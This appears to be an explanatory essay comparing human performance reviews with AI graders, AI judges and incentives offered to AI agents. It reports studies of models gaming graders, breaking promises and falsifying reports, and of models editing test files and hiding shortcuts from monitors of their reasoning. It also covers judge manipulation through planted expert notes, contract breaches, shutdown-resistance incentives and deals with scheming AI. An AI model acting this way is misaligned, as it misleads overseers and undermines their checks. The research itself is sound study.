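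About a third of the supervisors whose role the graduates knew learned that their opinion counted. This might have changed their behavior, but the gap between the two ratings was almost the same whether the supervisors knew or not. Some graduates might also have given up after drawing a supervisor they disliked. But the graduates had said beforehand which supervisor they preferred, and hiding the evaluator improved the work even in comparison with graduates who got their preferred one.

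About a quarter of the graduates left the study, mostly because they or a supervisor changed jobs, but hiding the evaluator's identity did not affect how many left. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary of the working paper, reports that the researchers also asked colleagues to guess which supervisor would be more positive, without telling them who the evaluator was. When the graduate knew who the evaluator was, colleagues picked that supervisor 57 per cent of the time, so at least some of the influence was visible to them.

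Hiding which supervisor will do the evaluation takes almost no resources, but it requires two supervisors who know the work about equally well. If one sees much more of it than the other, choosing between them at random will often leave the rating to the worse judge. The two must also want different favours while agreeing on what good work is. If both wanted to hear that the township was thriving, a graduate could please them both by saying so, without knowing which one would rate her.

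### Graders and AI models

Developers train many AI models by *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes whatever behavior led to high scores more likely. The grader may run tests on code or use another AI model to judge an answer. Like a supervisor, it checks only part of what the developers want.

A model that does what users want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

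They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded single quotation marks in code and OpenAI leaders who preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models responded, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy then used the quotation marks that the grader in its documents preferred, the grader had more influence than the leaders. Like the Chinese experiment, this changes beliefs about the evaluator but keeps the job the same.

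Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a capabilities training run for OpenAI's o3 model, with no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an imaginary European law. When the documents set two of these rivals against each other, the results changed much less over the run. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other tests.

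Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
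| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The large change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The 9 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because the good behaviour might disappear if the model's beliefs about the grader changed again. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

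These results come from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked reliably. They tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. But a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the training had not fully worked.

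A stronger check used two models whose training by another organisation, Redwood Research, had taught them to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. On one measure of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught the models more than how to edit them.

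### Why reward-seeking might spread

Training can reward a habit of pleasing graders even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts during training. If all of them are at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific trick gets reinforced about ten times, while a general habit of working out what the grader will reward could still help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to reach the same hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The argument depends on the habit carrying over from one task to another. A general habit of doing what the user wants could spread in the same way if graders rewarded it as reliably.

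Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more formal theory of why some traits become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that change how common a trait is. Developers could then test whether the variety of tasks or something else about the training causes a rise in reward-seeking, and change that cause instead of punishing each bad result.

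Punishing the signs of a problem can make the problem harder to detect. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In a small training run separate from its production models, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

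If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Most shortcuts were still mentioned, so reading the reasoning remained useful. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

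### How far the parallel goes

If an employer punishes workers who admit to cutting corners, fewer will probably admit it, but they may cut corners just as often. A worker who knows the boss's opinion and a model that has learned the grader's preferences can both win approval without doing the work that approval was supposed to reward. A good rating is then weak evidence of how either will behave when the evaluator is absent.

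The causes differ, however. A civil servant flatters her supervisor because she wants a permanent job, and she may stop once she has it. Training changes the model itself by making high-scoring behaviour more common. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can earn high scores without representing the grader or the idea of a reward. A model that learned to edit test files may therefore keep doing so after training, even when nobody is scoring it.

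Researchers can also make two copies of a model, give them opposite beliefs about the evaluator and compare them on the same task, which no employer could do with staff. De Janvry and colleagues could only compare different people, and had to rely on surveys to learn what those people were doing.

Hiding the evaluator's identity worked in China but may not work as well in training. The graduates could not find out which supervisor would evaluate them, so they turned to work that both valued. Developers could likewise switch between several graders at random, but this would discourage a model from trying to please any one of them only if the graders had different blind spots and the model could not tell which was in use. In some tests, the o3 models that Højmark and colleagues studied searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of attempts. A model that can identify its grader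 this way could still tailor its work to please it.

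## AI models as reviewers

A maintainer who reads every change, or a principal who often visits classrooms, can notice what a metric misses, but few organisations can afford such close review. An *AI judge*, an AI model that grades or compares the work of people or other AI systems, costs far less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five language models from 2026 compare pairs of answers. The typical model took about three seconds per pair and cost about $1.50 per 1,000 pairs.

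To replace a good human reviewer, an AI judge would have to agree with people who know the work about as closely as those people agree with each other. It would also have to give the same work the same verdict each time, judge everyone's work by the same standard, and ignore remarks irrelevant to quality.

### How an AI judge works

The judge receives the work, some instructions and often a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that describes what deserves each score. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a judge to review how AI agents handled complaints from simulated customers of airlines, hotels and other businesses. The judge read the whole conversation and scored how the agent treated the customer, how well it managed the process and how suitable the outcome was, each from 1 to 5. The agent's final score was the average.

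Other judges see two pieces of work and pick the better one. Leniency can't affect that choice, but the choice doesn't show whether either piece is good enough.

More elaborate judges receive the agent's full record, including the commands it ran, and have tools for checking the result. If an agent reports that it moved 200 rows of data to a new database, the judge can open the database and count them. *Typed decision models* are much simpler and return only a probability for each permitted answer, without an explanation. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical language model cost 37 times as much as the typical typed decision model.

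A principal can use an AI reviewer's verdict to decide whether to accept finished work. Developers can also use it as a reward in training, where a small error may do more harm. Lukassen and colleagues found that an irrelevant cue, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, often moved a typed decision model's probability by more than 10 percentage points without changing which answer it chose. This doesn't affect someone who reads only the verdict. But if developers use the probability as the reward, training will favour answers that contain the cue.

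### When a rubric becomes a metric

A score from an AI judge with a fixed rubric is much like a metric. An outsider could run the same judge on the same work and would usually get the same result. When Lukassen and colleagues sent their 2026 language models the same everyday questions and answers twice, the models repeated 91 to 98 per cent of their verdicts. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated nearly all of theirs. A formal contract could therefore make pay depend on the score, just as a sponsor's contract can make a diver's pay depend on a judge's mark.

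The score then has a metric's faults too, because a worker who knows the rubric can concentrate on the listed criteria and neglect everything else. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe AI judges that assess how well chatbots report the news. They publish the standards the judges apply but keep the test questions secret, so that AI companies can't tune their products to those questions.

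Still, applying a rubric takes more judgment than running a test. A criterion such as "the remedy should suit the harm" covers complaints that nobody foresaw, and the judge has to work out what it means for a ruined honeymoon or a cold pizza. The rubric sets in advance what matters, but not how well a given piece of work achieves it. A human supervisor can also decide afterwards that something missing from the rubric was important. An AI judge could do the same if its instructions asked only whether the work was good, but the answer would then depend on the model's standard of good work. Someone would have to compare that standard with the views of people who know the work.

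### Agreement with experts

Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, made this comparison for a tedious, error-prone scientific job. AI agents converted recordings from eight studies of mouse brains into a common format, so that a program could learn to predict the animals' behaviour and other features of the experiments from their brain activity. Metrics were an unreliable guide to the quality of the conversions. One agent averaged the recordings over such long intervals that much of the detail disappeared, yet the program did better with that agent's data than with the scientists' own version.

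Two people each rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions on a five-step scale, and their ratings correlated at about 0.61. Ratings from AI judges that could read the original paper and code correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.25. When the judges also received a reference solution that the scientists had written, the correlation rose to about 0.50.

The first human reviewer considered 159 of the decisions incorrect or worrying. The table shows how many of these the other reviewers also flagged, and how many decisions they flagged that the first reviewer had accepted.

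| Reviewer | Mistakes found, out of 159 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second person | 95 | 59 |
| Claude, unaided | 45 | 87 |
| Codex, unaided | 89 | 234 |
| Claude, with reference solution | 114 | 219 |
| Codex, with reference solution | 137 | 332 |

When given the reference solution, both AI judges found more of these mistakes than the second human reviewer did, but they also raised several times as many false alarms. They often marked down a decision for a superficial difference from the reference. Some of the false alarms may have been real mistakes that the first human reviewer overlooked, since the two human reviewers disagreed about one decision in ten.

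A reference solution also requires an expert to do the job first. This makes sense if many agents will attempt the same job, as when Zhang and Branson used the judges to compare newer models and different instructions. A reference solution doesn't help a principal who delegates a job because nobody has time to do it.

The complaint-handling study gives a much better result. Three people scored 200 of the conversations, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.77 to 0.83, depending on the criterion. Five AI judges had correlations of 0.74 to 0.87 with the three people's combined scores. Comparing these ranges makes the judges look slightly better than they were, because an average of three people's scores contains less error than one person's. If the correlation between two people's scores is typically 0.8, a fourth person's correlation with the average of the first three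 should be about 0.86. By that standard, most of the judges were slightly worse than another person would be.

The studies probably differ partly because a conversation contains nearly everything needed to judge it, while a decision about brain recordings may look sensible until someone inspects the data. The AI agents also differed widely in how well they handled complaints, which makes their conversations easier to rank. In the neuroscience study, most of the decisions were acceptable, and the judges had to find the few that weren't.

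An AI reviewer can rank work much as people do and still be lenient in its scores. In the complaint study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked conversations much as people did, but its scores for how agents treated customers were off by an average of 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Its scores were also generally higher than those of stricter judges such as GPT-5. A principal who accepts any work scoring above 4 would therefore accept far more with a lenient judge than with a strict one.

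### Taste in research

Some work has no reference solution because its value will become clear only much later. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their judgments.

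Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Because the test had only 92 pairs, the model's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70 per cent.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each one, while the model did little reasoning and apparently could not search the web. With more effort, both might reach different opinions. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody yet knows whether the proposals they preferred would produce better research. A model that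 disagreed with them could occasionally be right, but a score near chance is poor evidence that its judgment is better than theirs.

### Teaching a judge the experts' standards

An AI judge may need preparation, just as a new supervisor needs to learn the company's standards. Goldfarb and colleagues had senior experts review the same chatbot answers and explain their reasoning in interviews. The researchers used the interviews to write a set of standards, which other experts used to label a collection of examples. Where these experts kept disagreeing, the researchers rewrote the standard. After they finalized the standards, they adjusted the AI judge until its verdicts matched the experts' labels as closely as possible, then tested it on examples they had set aside.

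One AI judge sorted the sources that chatbots cited into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and decided whether a government controlled each one. On held-out examples, it matched the experts' final label 79 per cent of the time on source type and 97 per cent of the time on government control. Another judge decided whether an answer was politically neutral, which takes more interpretation, and matched the experts 86 per cent of the time.

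Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, design their own methods for assessing sources without help from the experts. The trained judge scored 0.79 at spotting bad sources, while the agents' methods scored 0.03 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This comparison exaggerates what expert reasoning adds. The coding agents had to invent their own scales and were then marked against a definition of a bad source that they had not been given. They also had no labelled examples and only one chance to revise their methods. A human newcomer might have done badly under the same conditions. All five researchers work at Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, so an independent test would be valuable.

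Even the trained judge did much worse when ranking whole answers by the overall quality of their sources. Its correlation with the experts was only 0.37, though this was more than twice that of the other two. This may be because answers that cite several sources differ little on average, so a few small errors can change their order. A judge that is reliable on each part of a rubric can still be a poor guide to overall quality, which is what a holistic review is meant to assess.

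### Favouring familiar work

An AI judge may have been built by the same company as the agent it reviews, which could bias its scores. Ng and colleagues had four models judge the same conversations and compared each model's scores with the average of the other three, after adjusting for how strict each judge was. Every judge favoured agents from its own model family the most. The advantage ranged from 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5 to 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

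These differences were too small to change the top of the ranking. All four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself, placed GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second. The bias would matter more in a close contest, or if training rewarded it over many attempts.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own work even when it has no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times, and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Two gave most selections one of two adjacent scores, an extreme case of compression. When Chae and colleagues excluded those two and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the overall advantage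 almost disappeared.

The judges then saw each selection labeled with its maker, sometimes falsely. They scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another language model's. The true author made no reliable difference. All ten judges showed this pattern, and most both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for the rest.

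In a second experiment, the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points and slightly lowered scores for feasibility, so the effect of a label depends on the work and the criterion.

The two studies are compatible. The judges in the complaint study read complete conversations, and could have recognised a familiar style or favoured the approach to customers that their own training had encouraged. Hiding the author's name would remove the effect of a label, but not the effects of familiar style or shared training.

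### A false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI judges could be misled even when they could check the facts by inspecting files, running code or querying databases. Each judge first reviewed an agent's work three times without any hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note to the judge's instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

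The note led judges to reverse up to 40 per cent of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task type. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but failed the agent because of the expert's supposed opinion.

The judge investigated properly, stated the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67 per cent of the cases where the note misled Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 75 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The verdicts that took the most steps were also the most likely to change. The two smaller judges more often stopped looking too early or invented evidence. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

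The worker in Canice Prendergast's "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" also reports the boss's opinion instead of the evidence, but he does it to earn a bonus, while these AI judges gained nothing from agreeing. Their training may have taught them to defer to people who sound confident, although the experiment can't show where the habit came from.

Some of other people's opinions are right, so a judge that ignored them all would miss useful corrections. The note corrected 30 per cent of the verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had got wrong without it, but spoiled 18 per cent of those it had got right. A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced the harmful changes to 5 per cent, but also reduced the helpful ones to 12 per cent.

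Suppose a judge working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a human reviewer leaves a note on every case. Suppose also that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the judge's, and that the judge never changes a verdict the note supports. The judge would then be right in about this many cases:

| How often the human's note is right | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 | 82 |
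| 50% | 76 | 79 |

The warning helps when the notes are unreliable and does slight harm when they are good. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues conclude that a judge should credit an earlier opinion only when its own investigation supports it. None of the four remedies they tried achieved this.

The agent under review can also supply such a note. When the researchers placed the false verdict in the middle of the agent's own record, it still had about half the effect it had in the judge's instructions. An agent might therefore gain from writing "an expert has confirmed that this meets every requirement", much as a junior official gains from doing small favors for the boss.

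The party who runs the judge can bias it even more easily. Suppose a firm and a contractor agree that an AI judge will decide whether the contractor has earned a bonus. The firm could avoid paying the bonus by adding one discouraging sentence to the judge's instructions. The notes that wrongly condemned good work were more effective than those that wrongly approved bad work in four of the five types of task, so this asymmetry would favour the firm. To be safe, the contractor would have to see everything the judge receives, not just the rubric.

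An answer's tone can mislead an AI judge even when the answer makes no claim about its own quality. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of answers, one clearer than the other, and rewrote one answer in each pair in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the clearer answer had the emotional tone, the typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent. Tone also biased the 2026 language models, although they were much less sensitive to the order of the answers than older models. Swapping the order changed at most 6 per cent of their verdicts beyond those that changed by chance, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of the effect of tone may reflect sound judgment, because an answer full of anger or despair can also be less clear.

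### Several judges and a few people

Asking several supervisors to rate a worker helps because their personal preferences and errors partly cancel out, and the same applies to AI judges. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If each is still right 80 per cent of the time, but all three make the same mistake in 15 of every 100 cases and only their remaining errors are unrelated, the majority will be right only about 84 per cent of the time.

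AI judges seem to share many of their errors. In the neuroscience study, judges given a reference solution correlated with each other at about 0.73, more closely than they did with people. Zhang and Branson also tried flagging a decision only when both Claude and Codex objected to it. This left 191 false alarms, hardly fewer than Claude's 219. If the two judges' false alarms had been unrelated, about 68 would have remained. Having one company's model judge another's work did not improve accuracy either.

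Lukassen and colleagues found that cues misled language models and typed decision models in largely the same cases, with a correlation of 0.95. Many typed decision models are adapted language models, so a principal who combines the two may not be getting an independent second opinion.

High agreement among AI judges can be misleading. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared ratings of the models' behaviour by 151 people with ratings by a panel of three AI judges. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.51. On whether a model said too much, the AI panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count. The correlation for people's ratings was 0.44, presumably because a long answer can be worth reading. Adding a fourth AI judge whose ratings also followed word count would have made the panel look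 more reliable without bringing its ratings closer to people's.

Hiding the author's identity is easy and should remove the effect of labels. It works less well when the style is recognisable, just as METR's maintainers could sometimes guess which code came from an AI agent. Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the research proposals in a common style before they were judged. This may suit a proposal, but rewriting a computer program or a letter to a customer would change the work being reviewed.

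Another remedy for yes men, collecting an opinion before revealing anyone else's, also applies to AI judges. A principal can start an AI judge in a fresh session without the earlier reviews, then compare its verdict with them. The principal still has the information in a human reviewer's note, but the note can't influence the judge's verdict.

Spot checks by people are harder to replace. Zhang and Branson recommend concentrating human review on the steps where agents are likely to go wrong, and an AI judge can help find those steps. In their study, Codex flagged 323 decisions without using a reference solution. A person who rechecked only those decisions would have seen 89 of the 159 mistakes, compared with about 42 in a random sample of the same size.

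A typed decision model's probability can also help identify which verdicts to check. For most kinds of irrelevant cue, verdicts that such models gave with less than 60 per cent confidence changed about ten times as often as those given with more than 90 per cent. But an emotional tone, or a made-up citation in the better answer, could overturn even confident verdicts.

Some of the checks should still be random. The person who looked only at what Codex flagged would never see the other 70 mistakes and might conclude that the judge had missed nothing. A random sample gives an estimate of how many mistakes the judge misses, and shows whether that changes when the agents or the work change.

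Spot checks can make a human supervisor more careful with all her ratings, because she doesn't know which ones will be checked. An AI judge, however, will repeat its mistakes unless someone uses the results of the checks to change its instructions or training. The checkers must therefore know the work well enough to correct the judge and have time to do so, and most organisations lacked such people in the first place. An AI judge lets a few of them cover much more work, but only if their corrections also hold for the cases they don't see.

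## Whether an AI agent can be party to a relational contract

A supervisor's opinion affects how people work because it has consequences, such as a bonus or a promotion. An AI agent draws no salary, so even a perfectly accurate review would have to influence its later work in some other way. The principal might promise to treat the agent well later if it does good work now, but it isn't obvious that an AI agent needs such a promise or could respond to one.

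*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an employment contract with a *reward function*, the rule that scores what an AI system does in training. Both leave things out because nobody can foresee every situation, describing them all would take too much work, and some of what people want is too hard to measure. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system got high scores by circling around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

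In the main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom supply the terms it leaves out. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for the damage or lose the job, and she would probably feel guilty.

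Legal scholars count all of this, including the guilt, as part of a relational contract. Economists mostly use the term for agreements enforced by the threat of losing a valuable relationship or a good reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can consult a community's norms to work out what an instruction implies. That would help with clarity, which is knowing what the other side expects. But a robot that knows people value vases still needs a reason to avoid them.

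An AI system's designer chooses its goal, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the two share the same interests only if the reward function matches what people want. Otherwise, success for the system differs from success for its designer, much as it can for a worker and an employer. An agent that wants exactly what its principal wants needs no promise, so a relational contract could be useful only with an agent that wants something different.

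A relational contract with an AI agent would also require the agent to act differently depending on how it expects the principal to treat it later. The agent must last, and remember, long enough for the principal to reward or punish it. The principal must have something the agent values, and the agent must be able to believe the principal's promise.

### Breaking contracts when it pays

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tests whether AI models keep agreements that nobody enforces. In its main simulation, a customer and a caterer have an 11-week contract, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles and were told to maximise their own gain. The games discussed here paired each model with a program that kept the contract until the model broke it.

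The share of games in which a model broke the contract first ranged from 16 per cent for Gemini as caterer to 90 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol as customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the food, as a selfish party would when it expects no further dealings. It ended with money and food worth $366 on average, compared with $344 for a program that tried to keep the contract.

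Making the contracts easier to keep did not make the models more reliable. In a preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, 94 per cent of the customers' breaches looked deliberate, as did 56 per cent of the caterers'. Some of the caterers' failures were probably bad luck, since ingredients could spoil or fail to arrive.

The researchers then added a sentence telling the model that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. Warnings like this, and plain instructions not to break the contract, cut the breach rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the models also earned less.

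This is the best evidence here that expected future dealings can change an AI agent's conduct. But a direct instruction also worked, so a model might have read the warning as a hint about how the user wanted it to behave. The warning also concerned a trading partner, and an agent can treat a trading partner well on someone else's behalf. An AI agent that buys food for a hotel and pays the caterer on time is helping the hotel keep its relational contract with the caterer. The agent might do this well without caring how the hotel treats it.

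In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) studied the agent's relationship with its own principal. Two AI models did 60 tasks, such as finding a common slot in several calendars, answering questions about documents and planning a project. Each task was run four times, making 240 runs in total. In half the runs, the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success.

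When the models had no extra resources, they succeeded in 90 per cent of tasks with neutral wording and 87 per cent with bonus wording. A gap that large would arise by chance 62 per cent of the time. However, the experiment had little room to detect a benefit. Almost all the failures were on the 15 scheduling tasks, where there were nine successes with neutral wording and eight with bonus wording.

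The promise was also empty, because nobody was going to pay a bonus. The model had no history with the principal that could have made the promise believable. A person hired for a single task might also ignore a stranger's talk of continued employment. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a principal that had kept its promises many times.

The wording may also have mattered more in the catering games because the models there were choosing between two easy actions. Offering a bonus can't help a model find a free slot in the calendars if it is already searching as well as it can.

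In the other half of the runs, Su provided extra resources. The scheduling tasks went to a larger model with two and a half times the thinking budget. When an outside check caught a failure, the model got feedback and a second attempt. Success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60 to 100 per cent, and the cost across all the tasks was 4.8 times as high. (The paper's abstract gives a p-value of 0.008 for the scheduling gain, but the results section gives that figure for all 60 tasks under the incentive wording.)

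None of this is motivation. If an employer gives a junior clerk's work to a senior colleague, allows more time and returns mistakes for correction, the work will probably improve even if nobody tries harder. Su's own definition requires an incentive to depend on verified results, but here the choice of model depended on the task's value, and only the second attempt depended on a result.

### Lasting long enough to be rewarded

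Su also gives a mathematical condition for when an agent that persists will work hard. It uses a *discount factor*, δ (delta), which is the value today of $1 received at the next task. If the principal erases the agent's memory and replaces it after every task, δ is 0, because no later reward reaches the agent that earned it. If the agent gets *H* per task from working hard and *L* from shirking, after subtracting the cost of its effort, Su's condition is

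δ ≥ (*L* − *H*) / *L*.

Suppose a success earns the agent $10. Hard work costs it the equivalent of $4 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while shirking costs nothing and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. *H* is then $5 and *L* is $6, so δ has to be at least one-sixth, or about 0.17.

The proof overstates the agent's incentive to work hard, because it assumes that a shirker earns nothing after the current task and that a hard worker keeps earning forever. In Su's set-up, however, the principal can't see effort and stops the bonuses only after a verified failure. In the example, a shirker avoids a verified failure 60 per cent of the time, while a hard worker fails 10 per cent of the time and loses all future bonuses. The table shows the threshold with these probabilities included.

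| What the principal discovers | Smallest δ at which the agent works hard |
|---|---|
| All shirking, and no honest failures (Su's proof) | 0.17 |
| Every failure, whatever its cause | 0.42 |
| Half of all failures, with a $20 bonus for each verified success | 0.59 |

The bonus in the last row is larger because the principal verifies only half of the successes. The corrected thresholds are higher, but an agent could still meet them. If it doesn't otherwise discount the future, it needs a 59 per cent chance of reaching the next task with its memory and position intact, a modest requirement for an agent that keeps its files. When the principal verifies every success, a bonus above about $13.33 would make hard work worthwhile even with no future tasks.

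Su tested repeated dealing only in a simulation where the artificial agent was programmed to care about its future, so the results can't show whether a real one does. Even in the simulation, removing the agent's stake in a long relationship changed the return on the principal's spending by only 0.1 per cent, because the bonuses were already large enough without it. According to the theorem, a long relationship should matter most when checking is weak, but in a further test it raised effort by 2.2 per cent with weak checking and 4.8 per cent with better checking. Su acknowledges that this result doesn't support the theorem.

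Real AI agents can also forget a promise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) notes that an AI model forgets a negotiation by default, while the company it negotiated with can keep everything the company learned. The company could put a summary of the deal in the model's later instructions or train the model on documents about the deal.

The agent also has to keep its side of the agreement. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents emailed each other promises to send money or goods. Of the 525 promises that could be checked, the agents kept 31.5 per cent of those in neutral emails and 56.9 per cent of those in emails the researchers classed as misaligned. The agents could evidently follow through at times, so forgetfulness may not fully explain the broken promises, though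 the two kinds of promise may have differed in other ways.

A company may also replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name, files and mailbox. A reward that arrives after the change goes to a system that didn't do the work. In Baker and colleagues' economic model, a firm could hire a new worker every year and still make believable promises, but it paid each worker for their own success. A principal that wants to influence a particular AI model would likewise have to reward it before replacing it.

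### Something worth having

Su treats a bonus as a credit for future computing and does not claim that AI agents have needs or feelings. In the simulation, changing the bonus or the base pay had no clear effect on the return, while cutting the agent's authority reduced the return by 75 per cent. Authority matters because it determines which tasks the agent can complete, whether or not the agent wants authority.

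*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sets a lower standard, under which an AI system is a possible partner if it behaves better when offered a deal and its behaviour depends on whether the other side follows through. This standard defines "valuing" a reward by conduct, so an experiment could test for it. A researcher could give many copies of an agent the same work and promises, keep the promises to only half of them, and compare the two groups' later work. Neither Su nor Sajja and colleagues ran such an experiment.

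Redwood Research suggests several things an AI system might want, such as its own welfare, progress on a cause like animal welfare, or some influence over the future. A reward-seeking model might be content with high scores, which its developer can supply with very little effort or expense. *A taxonomy of barriers* raises the problem that if a developer can so easily give an AI system what it wants, the developer may have a moral duty to do so unconditionally, and would then have nothing left to bargain with.

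A relational contract that succeeds in motivating an AI agent also creates a danger. Su warns that any arrangement that makes continued operation valuable to an agent gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Employers usually benefit when workers want to keep their jobs, but a principal has to be able to stop an AI agent at any time. The threat of dismissal, which human relational contracts rely on heavily, is therefore risky to use on an agent.

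### Promises to AI systems

Most proposals for making promises to AI systems aim to reduce the risk from systems with harmful goals, not to get better work from ordinary ones. Kokotajlo (2024) suggested that developers credibly promise to treat certain advanced AI systems more like employees and less like property. This would be fairer to any systems that turned out to have interests of their own, and it would give any that turned out to be disloyal an alternative to fighting their developers.

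Redwood Research proposes that developers pay *early schemers* to reveal their disloyalty, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. Early schemers are AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a real chance of taking control. Such a system might accept because it has few better options and expects a more capable model to replace it soon.

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot sue, so the developer would give the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. The system could direct some of the spending once the developer had partly checked its cooperation. The foundation would hold most of the money for years, until better tools could show whether the system had kept its word. This resembles having a supervisor on a fixed wage rate a worker, since whoever decides on payment no longer saves money by withholding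 it.

Redwood Research sees the credibility of human promises as the main obstacle and suggests that a larger reward can make up for some doubt. The reneging constraint shows why that may fail. Suppose a system will cooperate for an expected $1 million and thinks the developer has an even chance of paying. An offer of $2 million looks sufficient, but if breaking its word would cost the developer $1.5 million in lost cooperation, the developer would pay $1 million and refuse to pay $2 million. A system that understood this would believe only the $1 million offer. Redwood Research accepts that implausibly large offers could reduce trust, and giving the foundation the money at the start would avoid the problem.

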